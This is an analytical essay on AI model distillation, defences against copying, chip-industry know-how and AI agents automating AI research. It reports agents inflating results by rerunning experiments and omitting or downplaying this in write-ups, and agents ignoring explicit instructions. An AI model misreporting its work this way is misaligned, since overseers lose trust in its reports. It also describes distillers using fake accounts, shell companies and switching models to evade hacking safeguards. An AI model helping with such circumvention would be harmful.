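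Companies may have obtained some of the data without an Anthropic account. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own resale service, probably to collect such conversations.

Lambert suggests that each exchange contains about 10,000 tokens. At that rate, MiniMax's 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion tokens, and the 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek would contain 1.5 billion, less than half of the R1 dataset.

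### The replies and the evidence

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the June letter. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His point is fair about distillation in general, but it doesn't answer the allegations about fake accounts and hidden identities.

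Anthropic linked the campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic said data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, but it hasn't released the underlying records. It also supports export controls and competes with these companies, so it has reasons to attribute their progress to copying.

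The US government has since backed the accusations. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused six companies, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. It called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but all three came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. It also puts the total for all six companies in the billions of tokens, far fewer than Lambert's average would imply for Alibaba alone.

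Even accurate counts would not show how much the companies gained. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that favours a tougher response, acknowledges that test scores can't separate Chinese developers' own advances from gains from distillation. The clearest evidence would come from training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies can do.

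Researchers can also look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and check whether other models use them as often. Judging by such comparisons, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

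### Blocking the copiers

*DistillGuard* (2026) explains that distillation is hard to stop because a single prompt from a distiller looks the same as one from an ordinary customer. A provider has a better chance of detecting it by looking at many accounts together. Anthropic searches for large numbers of similar prompts on a few valuable skills, and for accounts that share payment details or send requests at coordinated times.

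Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful for training by now showing a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learn less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learn something. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method distillers had used to expose the hidden reasoning. Users who show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity.

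The American agencies recommended a more aggressive defence, in which developers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. A developer that suspects the wrong customer would give that customer worse answers. *DistillGuard* points out that providers have no principled way to predict whether the harm to distillers would justify the harm to everyone else.

A company can still buy transcripts that somebody else has recorded. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns. But the buyer can't choose the questions, so buying transcripts is a slower way to meet a developer's particular needs.

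Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. Anthropic was asking Washington for help by June (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). By mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

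Later that month the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the order, along with recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry attributed Chinese companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment. The ban may reduce those companies' sales, but it doesn't stop them from collecting Claude's answers.

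Pressure on the Chinese developers grew in November, when the US Commerce Department introduced another rule and American developers tightened access to their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both moves as a clampdown on tactics that Chinese companies had long relied on. The two restrictions reinforce each other because a developer with fewer chips needs a good teacher model more and has less compute to train on the outputs it collects.

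### Keeping the best models back

A leader can also refuse to sell its best model, or sell it only to customers it trusts. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil either. This is consistent with outsiders having little access to the models, and is reasonable evidence that withholding works, at least for a few months.

Withholding a model from wide sale is an expensive defence against copying, because the developer gives up most of the model's revenue and needs that revenue to pay for the next one. The developer may use the withheld model to train a cheaper one for the public, but rivals can then distil the cheaper model and indirectly obtain some of the same abilities.

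Developers can instead withhold a particular skill. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Withholding a skill therefore achieves little if another leading developer sells access to a model that is just as useful for copying it.

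A chipmaker rarely has to make this choice. TSMC can sell hundreds of millions of its most advanced chips without giving away the process, even though its rivals can take apart as many as they like. By contrast, every answer an AI developer sells could be used to train another model.

### Whether anyone could distil a fab

A foundry's customers do something a little like querying an AI model. They send in a layout and get chips back months later, and the foundry gives them design rules and models of how the process behaves. A customer could order test patterns to find out what the process can print, but it would learn only how to design for that fab, not how to run one.

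A chip teardown doesn't provide a method for turning its results into a working manufacturing process. In distillation, the training algorithm compares the student model's output with the teacher's and calculates how to adjust every weight. Nobody has an algorithm that compares two chips and calculates how to adjust thousands of manufacturing steps. If a rival's wire comes out too narrow, the cause could be the mask, the light, the resist or the etching, and its engineers have to run more wafers to find out.

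A rival could also feed inputs into a chip, record the outputs and design another chip that behaves the same way. This is closer to distillation, but it copies the circuit design, and the rival would still have to find a fab to make the chip.

The nearest equivalent in practice is for the owner to hand over the process, as SMIC is doing by licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong. Hua Hong gets recipes and access to SMIC's engineers, which it couldn't get by buying SMIC's chips.

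## How leaders fall behind and how long followers lag

Intel led the chip industry for decades. Then its 10nm process came out years late and TSMC overtook it, although both companies had access to the same published science and toolmakers. Rivals can't rebuild a process from the chips it produces, but a leader needs new know-how for every generation, so even know-how that is hard to copy can go out of date.

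### Intel's 10nm process

Intel first expected to introduce its 10nm process as early as 2015, but in July 2019 it was still promising the process for later that year, according to *Intel's New CEO Blames Years-Long Chip Delay on Being Too 'Aggressive'* (Pressman, 2019). TSMC had started volume production of its 7nm process in 2018, and despite the different names, that process had about the same transistor density as Intel's 10nm. In August 2019 AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, launched server chips made on TSMC's 7nm process. AMD has since taken a good deal of Intel's market share, according to *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (The Next Platform, 2025).

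Intel tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as at 14nm, an unusually large step. EUV machines weren't ready, so it had to print the finest layers with multi-patterning. It also replaced copper with cobalt in the lowest wiring and moved electrical contacts on top of the transistors' gates to save space. Critics have blamed each of these choices, but Intel never published the yields that would show which did the most damage. The lack of EUV can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7nm process didn't use it either. TSMC had also taken two smaller steps, with a 10nm process in 2017 and 7nm a year later.

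People disagree about what caused the delay. Bob Swan, who became Intel's permanent chief executive in January 2019, blamed the company's ambition. He said Intel had beaten the odds before, and "we set a more and more aggressive goal" just as progress was getting harder.

Tom's Hardware's *The pains of Intel* reports that most of Intel's factories make only its own processors, run the same recipes for months and measure only what one process needs, while TSMC's switch between many customers' products and have more inspection equipment. TSMC's approach costs more per wafer but suits a wider range of chips. Intel ran its factories the same way when it was ahead, though, so their organisation alone can't explain why it fell behind. TSMC's growing volume may have mattered more. By 2017 it was making the processors for Apple's iPhones, which gave it a huge order of small chips for each new process.

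The Next Platform blames Intel's problems on both arrogance and honest mistakes. It also argues that manufacturing knowledge is cumulative, so a company can't skip steps. This fits Cabral and Leiblein's finding that experience with the previous generation matters most. Cumulative knowledge could explain why one late process led to more trouble, but not why 10nm was late, since Intel had plenty of experience with the generation before it.

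### Too much at once, again

Swan said in 2019 that Intel had learned from the delay. Seven years later its finance chief, David Zinsner, gave almost the same explanation for another late process, 18A. "We tried to do too much at once," he told an investor conference in June, according to *Intel bit off more than it could chew with 18A process node* (Chen, 2026). Intel had expected 18A to be ready for production by late 2024, but it did not unveil the first 18A processors until January 2026.

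Intel introduced both a gate-all-around transistor and power wiring on the back of the wafer in its 18A process, while TSMC introduced only the new transistor in N2. Intel's engineers were also trying to improve performance and yield together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in either. AI developers avoid this problem by changing one thing per ablation. Intel eventually did something similar, fixing performance first and then working on yield every month.

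Zinsner also credits Intel's suppliers. The company had been reluctant to share its production data with them, and once it did, their advice made "a dramatic difference". Some of the knowledge Intel needed was therefore outside the company, probably with toolmakers that also serve its rivals.

Intel had planned to try both changes on an earlier process, 20A, to learn about yield, but it cancelled 20A in September 2024. In an announcement quoted in the discussion below Chen's article, Intel said that 18A's defect density was already below 0.40 per square centimetre. Under the simple yield formula, a 1 cm² chip would then have a yield of at least 67 percent. But Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, says 18A's yield was very poor when he arrived, according to 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026). Either the announcement was too optimistic, or many chips were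 failing for reasons other than random defects, such as being too slow or using too much power.

Tan said in November 2026 that Intel's 18A yield had reached 70 percent (Shilov 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). He didn't say whether he was counting chips that pass basic electrical tests, chips that also meet their targets for speed and power, or chips that Intel can sell. 快科技 notes that the industry usually means the first. The defect density implied by a 70 percent yield also depends on the chip's size. By the simple formula, it is 0.36 defects per cm² for a 1 cm² chip and 0.71 for a chip half that size, both well above the 0.09 that TSMC reported for N7. An average can also hide large differences between wafers, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zinsner has said some yield far more than others.

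Intel's foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though Intel had cut 18A's costs by 40 percent, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. Yield would have had to rise by two-thirds, for example from 42 to 70 percent, to produce that saving on its own, but cheaper processing may also have helped.

In March, Webb (2026, *Intel Foundry*) did not expect 18A to be cost-effective before 2027 and thought the foundry business might break even by 2030. At the time, Intel couldn't make enough of its older, cheaper processors, which use a refined version of the 10nm process. Zinsner was more optimistic in June, when he said Intel was ahead of schedule to reach good margins on 18A by the end of 2027. In November, Intel signed its first outside customer for 18A chips, an unnamed company that will use a version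 called 18A-P, according to Stan (2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

The next process, 14A, has started better. Zinsner said in August that its defect density was falling faster than on any Intel process since 22nm, which dates from the early 2010s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that defect density can fall fast and still be high, and that Intel may not count defects the way it did 16 years ago. Intel plans volume production for 2028. Zinsner expects 14A to be much easier than 18A because it reuses 18A's new transistor and power wiring. If he is right, much of what Intel learned from its trouble with 18A will carry over.

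### Samsung and GlobalFoundries

Samsung adopted EUV early and moved to gate-all-around transistors at 3nm, a generation before TSMC. But its second-generation 3nm process had a yield of only about 20 percent, according to PhoneArena's *With a low 20% yield for second-gen 3nm chip production*.

Much the same happened at 2nm. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones* (2026) confirms that Samsung brought the first 2nm phone processor to market. In April 2026, a Korean newspaper's unnamed sources put the yield in the mid-50s, below the roughly 60 percent that stable mass production usually needs, and expected it to fall to about 40 percent after the final processing steps, according to TrendForce's *Samsung 2nm Yields Reportedly at ~55%, Below Mass Production Threshold* (2026). If wafers cost the same, a working chip costs 1.75 times as much at a 40 percent yield as at a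 70 percent yield. Samsung has since delayed its 1.4nm process from 2027 to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*.

GlobalFoundries also began installing the first of two EUV machines in October 2017, less than a year before it announced that it was putting 7nm on hold indefinitely (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Gary Patton, its chief technology officer, gave Moore financial reasons for the decision in *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*. He said that research costs were rising while fewer customers needed the newest process, and that about 75 percent of the market would still be using 12nm or older processes in 2022. Patton had reason to stress strategy over technical trouble, but his account fits the expense of developing leading-edge processes, and the company said it would probably sell the EUV machines.

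### A closed frontier with a changing leader

GlobalFoundries' exit left only Intel, Samsung and TSMC trying to make the most advanced chips, as IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* noted. No newcomer has joined them in the eight years since. Yet Wong and Plummer estimate that Intel went from about three years ahead of everyone else to about three years behind.

The lead can therefore change hands even when the frontier is closed to newcomers. A newcomer has to acquire machines, customers and decades of process knowledge all at once. A company already at the frontier has most of these and can overtake the leader by doing better at one or two generations. The leader also has to keep choosing which new methods to bet on, and its experience with old methods doesn't guarantee it will choose well.

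Which companies stay at the leading edge depends partly on money. Intel survived a decade of mistakes because its processors still sold, and in 2025 the US government took a 10 percent stake in the company. GlobalFoundries, then owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment company, Mubadala, chose to stop spending on the leading edge.

If AI training is like chipmaking, a small group of developers should stay ahead of everyone else for years, but the leader within the group could change often. It would count against the analogy if a newcomer reached the frontier, but not if one company in the group lost the lead to another.

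### How far behind followers are

SMIC's N+3 process roughly matches the density of TSMC's N6. TSMC began volume production of N6 around the end of 2020, and the first Huawei phones with N+3 chips went on sale in late 2025. SMIC was therefore about five years behind, a slightly longer lag than at 14nm. By mid-2026, SMIC still hadn't matched TSMC's 5nm process, which went into production in 2020.

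For AI models, the best measure of lag comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025.

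| Follower | Leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 14nm process (2019) | TSMC's 16nm process (2015) | Over 4 years |
| SMIC's N+3 (2025) | TSMC's N6 (2020) | About 5 years |
| Chinese AI models, 2023 to 2025 | American frontier models | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Closed frontier models | 4 months on average |

The four-month figure for open-weight models comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The same comparison gave three months in October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress. So the lag could be four to seven months, depending on the method.

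The scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. By the central estimates, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded that score five months earlier.

Percentage gaps can make followers look closer than they are. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Percentages of a score can be meaningless when the zero point is arbitrary. On Epoch AI's scale, an 8-point gap is about 5 percent of a leading score of 159. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be nearly 14 percent, but the time lag wouldn't change.

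More recent models may have narrowed the gap. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the tests, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent index.

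All these comparisons use released products. A developer that withholds its best model is further ahead than the index shows.

AI generations are also much shorter than chip generations. By the time SMIC matched N6, TSMC had already introduced its 5nm, 3nm and 2nm processes. The 8-point gap for open-weight models is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released several models in between. Followers in both industries are several releases behind, although an AI release is usually a much smaller step than a process node. In calendar time, the lag in chips is still much longer. A customer who needs the best chips can't wait five years for SMIC, but many AI users could wait half a year for a cheaper model.

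### A newcomer and a developer that slipped

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, about level with o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. No company has entered leading-edge chipmaking this quickly.

xAI caught up partly by using an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are speculative, but if they are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for a model that scored lower than one OpenAI released a month later. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Know-how may therefore have saved OpenAI a lot of money without keeping a rich newcomer out.

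Meta fell behind and then recovered. After the poor reception of Llama 4 in April 2025, it reportedly discussed abandoning the open release of the largest version, Behemoth. In April 2026, ten months after it began hiring researchers from its rivals, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark. It scored 155.1, which was 2.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best OpenAI model then available. That gap equals about two months at the usual rate of progress.

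Meta took about a year to get back near the frontier, while Intel has been trying since 2019. Meta already had the compute to test its new researchers' ideas and could train a new model in months, but Intel has to spend years developing a process before it can find out whether its choices were right.

### What each view predicts

If know-how works in AI as it does in a fab, the AI industry should look different from one where software is easy to copy, or one where compute decides who leads.

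| | Fab-like know-how | Easily copied software | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leaders | A handful | Many | As many as can pay for the largest clusters |
| Newcomers | Rare, and dependent on a leader's help | Common, even with little money | Possible with enough money |
| Followers' lag | Years | Weeks or months, whatever their budget | Grows and shrinks with the compute gap |

By May 2026, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models within about 4 points of OpenAI's best on Epoch AI's index, and the best Chinese models it lists were roughly 8 to 9 points behind. This group of four leaders is slightly larger than the one in chipmaking. All four have vast amounts of compute, so either know-how or compute could be the barrier keeping others out. The small size of the group is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can copy a frontier model.

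The entry of newcomers is better evidence, and it suggests that compute matters more than know-how in AI. xAI reached the frontier in a little over two years, while Samsung, despite decades of experience and its own EUV machines, still struggles to match TSMC's yields. xAI hired researchers from leading developers and may have acquired much of their know-how that way, but hiring alone wouldn't have been enough to enter leading-edge chipmaking.

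The short lags are strong evidence against the idea that AI capability depends on know-how as hard to copy as a chip fab's. They also fit easy copying better than the simple explanation that leaders are ahead because they have more compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025, one point less than Grok 4, with about a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the compute. Followers with far less compute can get close to where the frontier was several months earlier, but none has yet taken the lead.

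### Is TSMC an exception?

Narayanan and Kapur make the best case that copying is easy. They studied six industries that need expensive infrastructure, including railways, electricity and aviation, and found that the companies that built it rarely kept much of the value. The two exceptions were TSMC, which has a near-monopoly, and cloud computing, where providers made it costly for customers to leave.

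Narayanan and Kapur's argument about AI rests on the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two developers sell equally good models that each cost $2 per million words to run. If both charge $3, either can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2. Neither earns enough to pay for training. Narayanan and Kapur think AI developers are unusually exposed to this because their models and costs are so similar. They expect developers to escape this price competition by selling products that customers find hard to replace, such as an AI agent that has learned how a company works. The lasting advantage would come from the customers' knowledge rather than the developer's skill at training.

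Probably no AI developer has a position like TSMC's. But TSMC's near-monopoly doesn't fully explain its success, because it doesn't explain why customers have so little choice. Intel and Samsung have the same kind of machines and want TSMC's customers, but they have struggled to win them, largely because of late processes and poor yields. Know-how helped to create TSMC's near-monopoly, so an AI developer could in principle gain one the same way if its training methods became much harder to match.

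The best reply to Narayanan and Kapur is that short lags don't prove the know-how is easy. The leading developers may stay level with each other because they have similar compute, and followers may stay close because they can learn far more from the leaders' models than SMIC can from TSMC's chips. If the leaders stopped selling their best models, the lag might grow even if the training methods were no harder than before.

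Epoch AI tentatively suggests that Chinese models have stayed about the same distance behind because the compute gap hasn't changed much. But the fact that both gaps are steady doesn't show that one caused the other, since a steady difference in know-how would produce the same pattern.

The next few years should provide a better test, because Epoch AI thinks American developers' new data centres could widen the compute gap in the near term. If compute explains the lag, Chinese and open-weight models should fall further behind. If knowledge spreads fast, they should stay about half a year behind despite having relatively less compute. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. The lag for open-weight models has also grown from three to four months, but that increase is too small to show which explanation is right.

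## What changes when AI systems do the research

Most of the evidence on how far followers lag comes from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which makes know-how easier to steal because what researchers used to carry in their heads ends up in files. But a leader can also use its best models, before anyone else has access to them, to develop the next ones, which could help it pull further ahead.

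### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. The share was over 80 percent in May and in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, also argues that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. If a researcher spends half the day coding, and AI makes only that half eight times as fast, the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

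Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

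IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so Claude was in effect grading itself. The figure also measures a share of tasks rather than a share of progress, and the tasks Claude leads could be the easiest ones.

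### Know-how in files

A researcher who spends a day finding a bug may write one line about it. An AI agent, a model that works through a task using tools such as a command line, does nearly everything in text, so its transcript records the commands it ran and often its reasons for choosing them. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions in August 2026 as part of its monitoring for dangerous actions.

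While debugging SmolLM3, Hugging Face's researchers remembered an old data-shuffling fault. If an agent had dealt with that earlier fault, a later agent could have found it by searching the logs, even if everyone involved had left the company.

When Anthropic tried to measure Claude's share of the work, it also produced a breakdown of a frontier developer's research into 378 narrow types of task. Epoch AI's own list, drawn from published literature and brainstorming, has just over sixty. A rival that obtained Anthropic's list could learn a good deal about how the company organises its work.

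A developer can also train its next model on the agents' most successful sessions. The skill then becomes part of the weights, so it is easy to copy, which tacit knowledge usually isn't. Researchers can't fully explain how they choose between two experiments, and a model trained to choose well may be no better at explaining it. But anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and use its skill, including someone who stole the weights. TSMC had to send hundreds of employees from Arizona to Taiwan to learn in working factories, whereas a developer can start a thousand copies of a trained agent in an afternoon.

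According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an early example came when OpenAI staff gave Sol a brief prompt, and it found the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran Luna's post-training script. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. Running a script also takes much less skill than inventing a recipe, but a developer would once have needed experienced staff to do this work.

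Agents also make secrets harder to guard. RAND's experts considered an insight harder to protect when many employees need it. A company whose agents need its best methods has to let thousands of agents read them.

### A head start from unreleased models

The second effect is a little like learning by doing in a fab, where making one generation helps with the next, except that an AI model does some of the work of developing its successor. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. It warned that leaders can run more copies of better models, so the capability gap could widen even if the ratio of their compute to followers' compute stayed the same.

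By autumn 2026, AI's effect on the pace of research looked larger. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

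That guess is much less certain than the scores. Anthropic was also changing in other ways, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as 3 times.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs in a public report could help a rival do that, some of Anthropic's know-how about automating research must be easy to write down. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep it secret, and outsiders can't check how valuable it is.

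Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

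For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. A follower restricted to the older model would have a real disadvantage on this kind of work. But this was a small pilot, and agents do best on tasks like speeding up a script, where they can tell immediately whether a change helped.

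### Can agents invent a training method?

In two tests in 2026, agents had to do more of the research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, to beat a strong existing method.

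On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. Its method also slowed training, and at equal training time the part of the method that counted achieved only 15 percent. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. This works because training results vary by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Written know-how is therefore worth less if nobody has checked it, and a rival that stole only the write-ups could waste weeks on methods that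 don't work.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. A researcher who knew the method had worked for someone else might have looked for a mistake in the code. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

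Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on each. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account of the study, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and ignored explicit instructions. The original authors were well placed to see what was missing, though they may have preferred answers that resembled their own.

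### How much judgement people still hold

The agents in both tests could write code and run experiments. They were worse at deciding which idea deserved more time, whether to believe a result and when to give up. Anthropic likewise sees "research taste and judgment" as the area where people have an advantage for now. If that is right, the hardest know-how to copy is still in people's heads, but there is less of it, and each person who has it can direct many agents. A rival with plenty of compute could then gain even more by hiring such a person from a leading developer.

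The two tests are weak evidence for this conclusion because they covered only three research questions between them. Even if agents could solve a third of such questions, they would fail on all three about 30 percent of the time. A company can also make many attempts. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of finding a good method for $6,000, twenty independent attempts would cost $120,000 and have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Someone would still have to pick out the real success from as many as nineteen misleading write-ups, so judgement would remain scarce even if good ideas became cheap to produce.

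Other evidence suggests that agents' judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the figure was 64 percent. The improvement between models is informative, but the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made poor choices.

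In another Anthropic project, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A clear score also doesn't guarantee success, since SDPO had one and agents failed there.

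### How soon followers get the same agents

The case against a lasting advantage is that developers sell their agents. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, and in June the company began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class. A rival that can't buy the newest model can use an open-weight one a few months later, or build its own. If models increasingly contain the know-how, a follower can buy some of the skill it once had to get by hiring people.

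Suppose a leading AI company is 7 points ahead of a follower on Epoch AI's index and both improve by 14 points a year, which puts the follower six months behind. The leader's new agents then double its pace to 28 points a year. If the follower gets equally useful agents six months later, the gap grows to 14 points and stays there. The follower is still six months behind, since 14 points takes six months at the new pace, but the leader's model is twice as far ahead in ability. If the follower never gets such agents, it is 21 points and nine months behind after a year, and both gaps keep growing.

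METR's data don't show which of these is happening. METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 across models from all developers, and by 1.9 for Anthropic's alone. The difference could mean that a leader is pulling away. METR suggests it could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

Followers also need compute to make use of agents. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A follower with a tenth of the compute can run about a tenth as many agents of the same kind, and testing those agents' ideas also takes chips. Anthropic writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. As agents take over more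 of the work, a follower should therefore be held back less by a shortage of skilled researchers and more by a shortage of chips.
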